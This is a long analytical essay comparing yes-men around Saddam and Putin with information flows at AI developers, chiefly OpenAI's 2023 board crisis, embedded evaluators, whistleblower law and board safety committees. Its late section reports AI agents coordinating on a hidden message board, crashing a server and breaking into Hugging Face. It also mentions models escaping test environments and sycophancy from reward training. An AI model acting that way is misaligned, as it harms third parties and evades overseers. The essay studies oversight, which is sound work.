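Outsiders made many of the same mistakes about Ukraine as Putin's officials. They also expected its army to lose quickly, so Russian planners could have made that mistake without being afraid of Putin. Saddam largely formed his own low opinion of American willpower, and his generals seem to have sincerely believed that the Americans could not supply a march on Baghdad.

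Fear and career worries better explain what officials reported about their own side. The Iraqi air force knew it was collapsing but reportedly told Saddam it would get stronger. Russian spies exaggerated the value of agents they had recruited. Someone near Sviatohirsk must have known which army was in the town. In these cases the people reporting had better information than any outsider, and an accurate report would have made them or their superiors look bad.

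Officials in safer jobs also hide their failures. Doubts about Curveball, an informant for German intelligence, stayed inside the CIA, which had already endorsed his claims and would have had to admit a mistake. An official who risks only embarrassment has a weaker motive to hide his failures, but a colleague usually shares it.

Democracies seem to do better at admitting mistakes afterwards. American inquiries published their findings on Iraq's weapons within about two years of the invasion. General Scott Berrier, who headed the US Defense Intelligence Agency, admitted that his doubts about Ukraine's will to fight had been "a bad assessment", while Gerasimov kept repeating his claim that Russia had taken Kupiansk. But the American inquiries came too late to prevent the war in Iraq. The inspectors' findings were available before the invasion and might have prevented it.

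Loyalty doesn't necessarily make an adviser less useful. In Lindsey's model, a leader should choose diplomats who partly disagree with him, because foreigners will find them more credible, but advisers who lean strongly his way. He can believe an adviser who wants what he wants, because that adviser has no reason to manipulate him. The people around Saddam and Putin were loyal in a different sense, in that they depended on the ruler for their position. An adviser in that situation can share all of a leader's aims and still be afraid to tell him that his plan won't achieve them.

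### The wars that went well

Writers on this subject tend to start from disasters. Egorov and Sonin motivate their theory with Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union, Japan's war on the United States, Saddam's invasion of Kuwait and Mao's Great Leap Forward. All four ended terribly, so they can't show how often rulers with the same kind of advisers succeed.

Suppose that 100 rulers each start a war, that 60 of them rely on yes-men, and that half the wars fail whether or not the ruler relies on yes-men. Yes-men will then be involved in 30 of the 50 failures and 30 of the 50 successes. A historian who reads only about the failures may well blame the yes-men, because he won't see that they were just as common among the successes.

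Failure is also so common that it needs no special explanation. According to Jost, states have fallen short of their goals in more than half of the international crises they have started since the Second World War, and many of those states were democracies.

Putin had a run of successes before 2022. Strachan points out that he came to power through victory in Chechnya, beat Georgia within days in 2008, took Crimea in 2014 and then rescued the Syrian government. One Western analyst wrote of his "undeniable genius". Shoigu, Gerasimov and Bortnikov already held their posts when Russia seized Crimea, and hardly anyone then suggested that Putin's advisers were misleading him. If they were just as deferential in 2014, deference alone can't explain why the 2022 invasion went so badly.

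One reply is that the advice got worse. Egorov and Sonin expect a dictatorship to decay as the ruler's crimes accumulate, and Putin did become more isolated after 2020. Another is that the earlier successes led to the mistake in 2022. Western governments had reacted weakly in 2008 and 2014, so an honest adviser could have told Putin to expect the same again. A ruler who has won four times with the same advisers also has good reason to keep trusting them.

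Cases in which a leader listened to a subordinate's warning are harder to find, because the disaster doesn't happen and there may be nothing for historians to investigate. Saddam dropped his plan for explosive boats when his intelligence chief told him it was impossible. Historians know about this only because Saddam later lost a different war and the Americans questioned his officials.

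## Leaders of AI developers and the staff around them

Embarrassment and career worries were enough to make some officials in Baghdad and Moscow hide bad news, and both are common in any company. AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, also share some conditions with Saddam's and Putin's governments. Their leaders have unusual power and well-known opinions, and their senior staff can become very rich if nothing goes wrong.

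The best-documented case is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, and much of the story has since come out in court. But the dispute was mainly about what Altman told the board, so it is weaker evidence about what his staff told him.

### Which conditions hold at AI developers

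The heads of AI developers have great authority, but some are much harder to remove than others. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders can't outvote him. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answers to Google's chief executive. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the formal power to dismiss Sam Altman, which in theory made him one of the easier to remove.

In May 2026 Altman testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against him and the company. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports his claim that the founders thought no single person should control artificial general intelligence, AI that is better than humans. He said that when they asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI after his death, Musk suggested it might pass to his children. Saddam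 similarly considered passing power to his son Qusay. Altman had a motive to tell this story about an opponent in court, but Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, also said Musk's push for a controlling stake felt aggressive.

Chief executives choose most of their senior staff, so they can select them for loyalty. But an AI developer that promoted docile, mediocre people would soon fall behind its rivals. Altman's senior colleagues included people who were not docile, such as Sutskever, one of the best-known researchers in the field, and Dario Amodei, who left to found Anthropic with other former OpenAI leaders.

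A company can end up with agreeable staff without anyone planning it. People who think the company is reckless may not apply, and employees who feel ignored may leave. The leader then hears more agreement, and all of it may be sincere.

Senior staff hold large stakes in these companies. Sutskever's stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion in May 2026, two years after he left, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Whether someone with that much to lose would report a problem depends on when they can sell their shares.

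Suppose a researcher has $10 million in shares and finds a flaw that has a 10% chance of halving the company's value within a year. Keeping quiet costs her $500,000 on average. If reporting the flaw would get it fixed but delay a product and lower the company's value by 2%, reporting it costs her $200,000, so she is better off doing so. But if she can sell all her shares next month, before anyone else notices the flaw, keeping quiet costs her nothing. OpenAI's staff were about to get a chance to sell shares when the board dismissed Altman.

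Under OpenAI's exit contracts, departing employees also risked losing their vested shares if they criticised the company. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, complained about this in a letter to Altman. Altman said he hadn't known about the threat. If so, it is one of the few public examples of something important not reaching the head of an AI developer.

Secrecy between teams is harder to judge from outside. AI developers have good commercial reasons to keep teams' work separate, since a researcher who knows everything can take it all to a competitor. At OpenAI, the clearer complaints are about what Altman told different people. Some of Amodei's team thought that Microsoft's 2019 investment gave it more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had told them, according to a summary of Karen Hao's book on the company in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 (*因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？*,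 2026). Telling people different things works only while they don't compare notes, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, later testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another.

The heads of AI developers express strong convictions in public. Several have said that AI far more capable than people is coming soon and could be extremely dangerous. Their staff therefore know what they think and can easily tell them what they want to hear. Altman described Musk as trusting only himself to make the right decisions when they weren't obvious to others. Saddam similarly told his advisers that analysis was his speciality.

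But Prendergast's yes-men do well because nobody ever learns the true answer. A chief executive who believes that the next model will be much better at programming finds out within months whether it is. Whether the model is safe can stay unclear for much longer, so flattering reports about safety would be harder to catch than flattering reports about ability.

### What protects an honest employee

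At an AI developer, the worst usual penalty for telling the boss that a model isn't ready is dismissal, and nobody risks prison or death. Rivals are eager to hire, so most staff have somewhere else to go, like the competent minister in Zakharov's model.

Employees can also talk to journalists, which hardly anyone in Saddam's government could do safely. Hao's book draws on more than 300 interviews with about 260 people, including more than 90 current or former OpenAI employees.

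Some employees are still afraid. In June 2024 a group of current and former staff, nearly all from OpenAI, published a letter asking AI developers not to retaliate against people who disclose risks after other routes have failed. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) notes that about half of the signers stayed anonymous. Those signers presumably expected retaliation.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher, says OpenAI dismissed him after he wrote a memo about what he saw at the company and refused to sign the staff letter supporting Altman. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi summarises his account and warns that it is only one side. OpenAI had not replied after more than a week. Even if Aschenbrenner is right about why he was dismissed, he was able to explain it on podcasts afterwards.

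The other big difference is that a board can dismiss a chief executive and a court can make him answer questions under oath. Former employees have used both routes. Twelve asked a judge for permission to weigh in on Musk's lawsuit, and soon afterwards another group sent OpenAI's board an open letter opposing the company's plan to give up nonprofit control, as Fortune reported. These routes inform directors, judges and the public, but not necessarily the chief executive, who may be the last to hear a complaint that his staff have taken elsewhere.

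### What OpenAI's directors said they had not been told

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The directors were supposed to put the mission of benefiting humanity ahead of profit, and they relied mainly on Altman to tell them what the company was doing.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, was one of the directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman. She gave her reasons in May 2024 on The TED AI Show, a podcast. She said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, though he presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. She also said he had several times given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes,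 so they couldn't know how well those were working. According to Toner, after she co-wrote a paper that seemed to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, he lied to other directors to try to get her off the board.

The complaint about ChatGPT is the most famous of these claims and perhaps the weakest, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a modest research preview, and developers had been able to use a similar model for months. However, Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). The claim about safety processes is more serious, because overseeing them was central to the board's job and the board had no other regular way to check what it was told.

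The claim about the paper is harder to assess. Sutskever, also a director, said in an October 2025 deposition that he had thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he had at one point supported removing Toner. So Altman didn't invent all the opposition to her, though he could still have exaggerated it to other directors.

Toner admitted that Altman could always give an innocent explanation for each case, but the directors dismissed him because of the whole pattern. Judging the pattern is a reasonable way to detect someone who often misleads people in small ways, but a group can also persuade itself that a series of muddles was dishonesty.

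In this story Altman is the subordinate. The closest parallel in Iraq is the case of Qusay and the seventy broken vehicles. A leader who hears about a department mainly from the person running it is in a poor position to learn of problems there.

### Sutskever's memos

Two senior executives gave the directors another source of information, which bypassed Altman. Toner said that in October 2023 they began telling the board about experiences with Altman that they hadn't felt comfortable sharing before, and sent documents and screenshots to support their accounts.

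Sutskever's 52-page memo to the board began by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He wrote a second memo criticising Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In his deposition he said he had sent the Altman memo only to the three independent directors, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, in a self-deleting email. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

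Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. He said he had been waiting until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. Sutskever was on the board himself, but he didn't warn the other directors during that year because he didn't think they would act.

Sutskever did little to check the claims in his memo. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and he said he fully believed what she told him. He wrote that Altman had been pushed out of his previous job for similar behaviour, based on what Murati said another executive had told her, but he didn't ask that executive. He also named several possible witnesses but didn't speak to them, and he knew of no other director who had. He later said the episode had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge.

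One example in the memo also looks less sinister on inspection. Sutskever accused Altman of setting Amodei against him and Brockman. By Sutskever's account, Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman dismissed, and Altman neither accepted nor refused. A man who can't bear to disappoint anyone would behave the same way as a leader who, like Saddam, was dividing his subordinates to prevent a coup.

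Another of the memo's accusations is now better supported. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about a lawyer's view on whether a new model needed to go before OpenAI's internal safety board, but Sutskever had never spoken to the lawyer. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports the account Murati gave under oath in 2026. She said Altman had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared the model to skip the review. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. She knows firsthand what Altman told her, but he could have misunderstood the lawyers.

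### Four days in November

The directors told almost nobody about their plan except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. He was in a hotel in Las Vegas, getting ready to watch a Formula One race, when Sutskever told him on a video call that he was fired.

The board kept its plan to dismiss Altman secret, but this left it badly informed about the decision. The directors did not foresee that the dismissal would destabilise the company, and Sutskever said he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. A few conversations with senior staff would probably have corrected him, but the directors couldn't consult them without risking a leak. Secrecy caused a similar problem for Putin's planners in February 2022.

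Murati became interim chief executive and quickly tried to bring Altman back, so the board replaced her. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered to hire Altman and his staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him there, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on a talk Murati gave in June 2026. Murati's signature came first, and Sutskever also signed. On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors behind the dismissal who kept his seat.

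About 91% of the staff signed the letter, but a signature clearly didn't mean that the signer thought Altman was honest. Murati signed after supplying evidence against him, and Sutskever signed after telling the board to dismiss him. Both said they were trying to stop the company from falling apart.

Toner offers three other reasons. Employees heard that their only choices were Altman's immediate return with a board he had picked or the destruction of OpenAI. Some were about to make a lot of money from the share sale. Some were afraid of Altman, because they had seen him retaliate against critics and knew he might soon be back in charge. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reports Toner's claim that a company lawyer also tried to intimidate her during the crisis.

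Fear probably explains some of the signatures on the letter, but it can't be the main reason. Hundreds of the signers had excellent prospects elsewhere and little need to please Altman, who did not work at the company at the time. They may have signed because they liked him, wanted the money or enjoyed working with their colleagues. The letter is good evidence that they preferred his return to the collapse of OpenAI, but very weak evidence about whether he had misled the board.

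### The outside review and the trial

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, it found that the previous directors had dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that their public statement accurately described their reasons, but that they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer. It concluded that they had the right to dismiss him but that his conduct didn't require it.

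Altman's supporters can fairly point to that last finding. But the board had accused him in its statement of not being candid, and the summary doesn't state whether he had been candid. OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop (2024) notes. The committee was also part of the board that took over after his return, though Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of its two members.

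Many of the same people testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit in 2026. Toner testified that she was used to the board not being informed about things, according to the Daily Journal. She said the directors had acted because of a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

Altman rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest and said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". The jury rejected Musk's claims in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled the directors, because Musk had accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose.

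Most of the witnesses had some reason to lean one way:

| Witness | What they knew at first hand | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Toner | What Altman told the board | Lost her seat when he returned |
| Sutskever | Conflicting things Altman told him and a colleague | Took much of his memo from Murati; runs another AI company |
| Murati | What Altman told her, including about the safety review | Runs another AI company |
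| Zilis | How the board reacted to ChatGPT | Works for Musk and has four children with him |
| Altman | What he said and what he meant by it | His job and reputation were at stake |

Sutskever's testimony is more convincing because he repeated his accusations in court even though he owns OpenAI shares and would lose a fortune if the company collapsed. Murati's wish for Altman to stay also makes her testimony more convincing.

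However, there are fewer independent accusers than there seem to be. Toner relied partly on what Sutskever and Murati told the board, and Sutskever relied on Murati. In 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published a long collection of concerns about OpenAI's leadership. News outlets had already reported much of it (Fortune, 2025), so its length adds little to the evidence.

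It seems likely that Altman left his directors with a wrong picture of several subjects, because directors and executives who disagreed about whether he should be removed have described similar behaviour. The published evidence doesn't settle how much of this was deliberate.

### What reached Altman himself

There is much less evidence about whether Altman's own staff misinformed him. The most relevant remark comes from Toner, who said the two executives told the board there was "no point in giving him feedback". In one section of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of subtly retaliating after Murati gave him feedback. If that is true, Altman got at least one frank report, and his reaction made another less likely. The accusation came from Murati, and Sutskever didn't check it with the colleague who had been at the meetings.

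Evidence at the trial also included a very frank report, sent while Altman was out of the company and no longer Murati's boss. He texted her to ask whether things were "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

### Other developers

No other AI developer has had its internal arguments examined in public as thoroughly as OpenAI. Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, is worth examining because he has a great deal of control and a reputation for impatience, but neither these traits nor the trial testimony shows what its engineers tell him. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that witnesses said he had a hot temper and lacked the technical competence to oversee AI development. Those witnesses had mostly known him at OpenAI, before xAI existed.

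The evidence on Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta is no better. A current and a former employee of Google DeepMind signed the 2024 letter on retaliation, which suggests that the worry isn't limited to OpenAI, but two signatures can't show how common it is.

We know about OpenAI because its board rebelled and a co-founder sued. A company whose directors never noticed a problem would have left no memos for a court to read, so we can't conclude that OpenAI's leader heard or told less truth than the leaders of other AI developers.

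### Fear at Nokia and flattery elsewhere

Researchers have studied the same problem in ordinary firms, whose leaders had no special technology and were not seen as dictators. In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (2016), Timo Vuori and Quy Huy examined how Nokia, once the world's dominant maker of mobile phones, lost the smartphone market between 2005 and 2010. They interviewed 76 people, including top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts.

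Vuori and Huy found that Nokia's top managers feared competitors and shareholders, and pushed their subordinates hard for new products without fully explaining how serious the threat was. Middle managers feared their bosses and colleagues, so they kept quiet about problems or promised more than they could deliver. As a result, the top managers thought Nokia's software was better than it was and put too little into the long-term work it needed.

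People at Nokia distorted information without being terrorized. They feared losing status, resources or a promotion, but the engineers could find other jobs, and Finland has a free press and working courts.

The study has the same weakness as the interviews with Saddam's generals, because Vuori and Huy spoke to people after the failure, when it suited them to blame fear. It also covered only one company, whose rivals may have had frightened managers too and still done well.

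For *Set Up for a Fall* (2011), Sun Hyun Park, James Westphal and Ithai Stern surveyed chief executives of many American companies and people around them. They asked about flattery and how readily colleagues agreed with the chief executive's opinions, then compared the answers with what the companies did. Chief executives who received more flattery and agreement thought more highly of their own judgement and were less likely to change strategy when the company was doing badly. Poor performance then tended to last longer, and the chief executive was more likely to lose the job.

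The flatterers in that study didn't need to hide any facts. A chief executive could see the bad results in the accounts and still think his strategy was sound, because everyone he respected kept telling him so. Causation could also run partly the other way, since vain chief executives probably attract more flattery. Either way, the outcome is more like Saddam's confidence in his own reading of America than like the air force's rewritten report.

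### How far the comparison with dictators goes

The comparison is weakest on how leaders choose subordinates. The head of an AI developer may fear betrayal as much as the ruler in Egorov and Sonin's model does, and Altman's most senior researcher did help to remove him. But the head of an AI developer can't respond by hiring worse researchers, because the company's value depends on their work. He could pick docile managers to run legal, security or safety teams, where a decline in quality would take longer to show.

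The cases differ more in how much subordinates depend on the leader. Saddam's deputies stood to lose everything if he fell, while an AI researcher can find work elsewhere. But an employee with a large unsold stake in one company falls somewhere in between, and the closer she is to selling it, the more she benefits from a month without bad news about the company.

The conditions also vary a lot depending on what a leader wants to know. A chief executive can find out how capable a model is by testing it, letting customers try it, or asking outside evaluators. To find out whether staff are following a safety process, the executive has to rely more on the people responsible for it. OpenAI's directors depended on Altman in this way, as he depends on his own staff.

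For most purposes, then, Nokia is a better guide to AI developers than Iraq. Based on Nokia, we should expect softened reports and over-optimistic promises, probably about schedules and safeguards more than about the models' abilities. The main difference is that many people at AI companies would be rich enough to quit.

The freedom to resign helps the employee more than the leader. Amodei, Sutskever and Murati all disagreed with Altman about how to run OpenAI, and all now run other companies. General Hamdani could hardly resign, so he was still there on 2 April 2003 to tell Qusay where the Americans were.

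## Ways of getting bad news to the head of an AI developer

In May 2026 a team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents supposed to be working separately were writing to one another on a message board they had improvised, but the team didn't understand what this meant. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the tests resumed. About 700 agents then took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models had done it, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

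This timeline comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, which drew on details that OpenAI had released. Nothing in it shows that anyone hid the warnings from Sam Altman. The staff who saw them seem to have made the ordinary error of misjudging them. But a chief executive who hears no warnings can't easily tell whether that is because nothing is wrong.

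A second route for bad news is worth having even if it is unreliable. In the earlier example of an army that may not be ready for war, four layers of officials each passed on bad news half the time, so only one bad finding in 16 reached the leader. If the inspector also writes to the leader directly and half of his letters get through, the leader hears the bad finding 53% of the time. Of 100 leaders who will attack if they are 65% confident, about 17 then go to war with an unready army, compared with 28 or 29 without the letters.

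### Outside evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI developer with access like an employee's, but belongs to an outside organisation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to using embedded evaluators in September 2026 and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

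OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had promised employee-like access in September, but the pilot offers less. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
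|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Six METR staff | Six Apollo staff, for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| What they can see | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and some researchers | A handful of models with their written reasoning, and selected internal tests |
| What the company can remove | Information in set categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only internally |
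| Who sees the findings | The public, after redactions | The public, in two reports, after redactions | The public, after redactions; the board's safety committee, in full |

*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes METR's terms at Anthropic. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describe Apollo's. OpenAI can also delay bad news, because its principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

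Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. This arrangement is weak as public oversight, but it might give Altman more early warnings than a report published months later.

OpenAI's tightest restrictions are on talking to staff. If an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards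 exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they may ask to speak to other employees.

METR had already shown what a well-informed outsider can do. It began studying Anthropic's research in August and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR used its right to disclose this.

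These redactions keep evidence from the public but not from Amodei. A British parliamentary committee asked about them in late November. On 4 December White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the unredacted report because the information could speed up other developers. She accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify.

Amodei could also compare METR's estimate with what his staff believed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and someone can work much faster without the company's models improving at the same rate. A leader who listened only to enthusiastic staff might still have believed the larger number. Anthropic's leaders don't seem to have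 believed it, since the company's private estimate of the overall speed-up was just below two.

An evaluator like this would have been a good way to get news of the seventy broken vehicles to Saddam, because Qusay would have found it harder to silence an outsider with a right to publish than to silence his own staff. But even an evaluator with full access to the Iraqi army would not have changed Saddam's opinion of American courage.

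An outsider might also have found the flaws in Russia's invasion plan, but Putin would never have shown it to one, since he was hiding it even from his foreign minister. Secrecy limits outside review at AI developers too, though less severely. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish anything about that model.

Both companies also choose their evaluators and can end the arrangement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. He points out that METR has few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and that METR itself has disclosed strong social ties between some of its people and employees of AI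 companies. A bank examiner, by contrast, has legal authority. These are good reasons not to rely on METR to stop Anthropic from doing something, but they matter less if Amodei only wants to know what is wrong.

### What happened to the evaluators' contact

OpenAI fired three safety researchers two days after its president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with outside evaluators. Koch (2026) describes these events in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary written with two other supporters of whistleblowers. One of the fired researchers, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

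OpenAI said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the board's safety committee and two other OpenAI bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied going beyond their jobs and wrote that OpenAI was still working out its policies during the investigation. Jasmine Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email because the IT department had failed to remove her access, and that she had reported it within minutes. According to Koch, Mikita Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

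Outsiders can't tell who is right, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for the firings that it can't publish. The three also have an interest in being believed when they say the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak, but the claim is plausible. Iraqi factory managers kept blocking UN inspectors despite Saddam's orders to cooperate, because helping too much seemed more dangerous than helping too little. An OpenAI researcher who has watched METR's contact lose his job may reach the same conclusion, whatever Altman says about access.

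### Legal protection for whistleblowers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report, and can make it to a superior, the state attorney general or a federal authority. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with the act.

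The act also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, which is the part most useful to a chief executive. The company must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and pass reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer of wrongdoing, the company need not share it with that officer. At least on paper, these rules would have kept Qusay from running the channel as he ran the repair of the vehicles.

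The Hugging Face case shows the act's limits. The act protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might not cover an engineer on another team who saw the message board. The agents had been using the board since 12 May, and OpenAI disclosed the attack ten weeks later, so a quarterly report could have arrived too late. Above all, someone has to recognise that a problem is worth reporting. The act's list of recipients also leaves out private evaluators such as METR, so it offers little help to an employee punished for telling them too much.

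The EU's AI Office opened a confidential channel in November 2025 for reporting breaches of the AI Act, and the EU's general whistleblower protections were due to cover such reports from August 2026.

Laws like these work by letting employees sue employers who retaliate. That would not have helped Iraq's health minister, or General Popov, whom a Russian court sent to prison. The Fifth Service officers who misread Ukraine would not have used a channel for reporting bad news if they believed their own forecast.

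### Safety staff and the board

At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a new model needs. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. If Altman overrules the safety staff, their objection can still reach the board committee.

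The committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has some power. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial that the committee had formally asked for delays to two models, and that its requests for more data had in effect delayed others. He said nobody had objected.

The committee's weak point is how it gets information. OpenAI said in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its leadership would brief the committee on safety tests, although members would also hear regularly from the safety teams. OpenAI's directors in 2023 had similarly depended on Altman for information. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has its own staff, and could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier cases of models escaping their test environments.

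Most of the directors are also responsible for the business. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under its new structure, only two of the nonprofit's eleven directors don't sit on the company's board. They are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The other nine may be honest, but a warning that delays a product is bad news for them too.

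Transluce's pilot partly fixes this, because the committee will receive the full findings and Transluce can take complaints straight to it. The committee could compare what the executives tell it with what an outsider saw. Saddam also had bypass channels, but he had largely stopped checking what came through them. The committee would have the same problem if it were too busy to read the reports.

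### Assigned critics and scored forecasts

A leader can also order someone to disagree with him. In a 1986 experiment, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups of business students work on a case. Groups with an assigned devil's advocate produced better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. However, the consensus groups enjoyed working together more, which may be why leaders let the practice lapse.

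Sincere disagreement seems to work better than assigned disagreement. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth and colleagues, 2001) found that people had more original thoughts when they faced a sincere dissenter than when they faced someone playing the part. Hamdani disagreed sincerely in 1995, and Saddam humiliated him for it. If Saddam had asked him to play the enemy, Hamdani could have given the same talk as an exercise, and perhaps the next two speakers would not have changed theirs. But a leader can more easily ignore a critic when everyone knows he was assigned to criticize.

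Scored forecasts deal more directly with the incentive in Prendergast's model, which depends on nobody ever learning the true answer. If an employee writes down a probability and the company later scores it against what happened, he does best by giving the probability he believes.

Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied Google, Ford and an unnamed company that let employees bet on outcomes such as sales or whether a project would finish on time. At all three, the markets' forecasts were more accurate than those of the companies' own experts, with a mean squared error as much as 25% lower. Google's market was too optimistic, so betting doesn't remove employees' optimism. The bias shrank over time, and more experienced traders bet against it.

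Forecasting would suit an AI developer's questions about schedules and model abilities, which are answered within months. It would work less well for safety. If a group of forecasters gives a 2% chance of a disastrous escape this year and none happens, that barely shows whether 0.2% or 10% would have been a better estimate. Forecasts of smaller failures, such as how many models will break out of their test environments before June, would give quicker feedback.

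Somebody also has to act on the scores. The Russian estimate that nine in ten Ukrainians would welcome or accept an occupation could have been scored, but Beseda kept his post.

### AI models as advisers

Leaders increasingly read summaries and judgements written by AI models. A model has some advantages over a nervous official, because it has no pension or shares to lose and can't be sent to prison. It can also read every message from every team, which would help when several people each know only part of a problem.

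Leaders also have less choice about this than they might like. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much evidence that they had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly, much as Prendergast's boss pays for reports he likes. This can produce model sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

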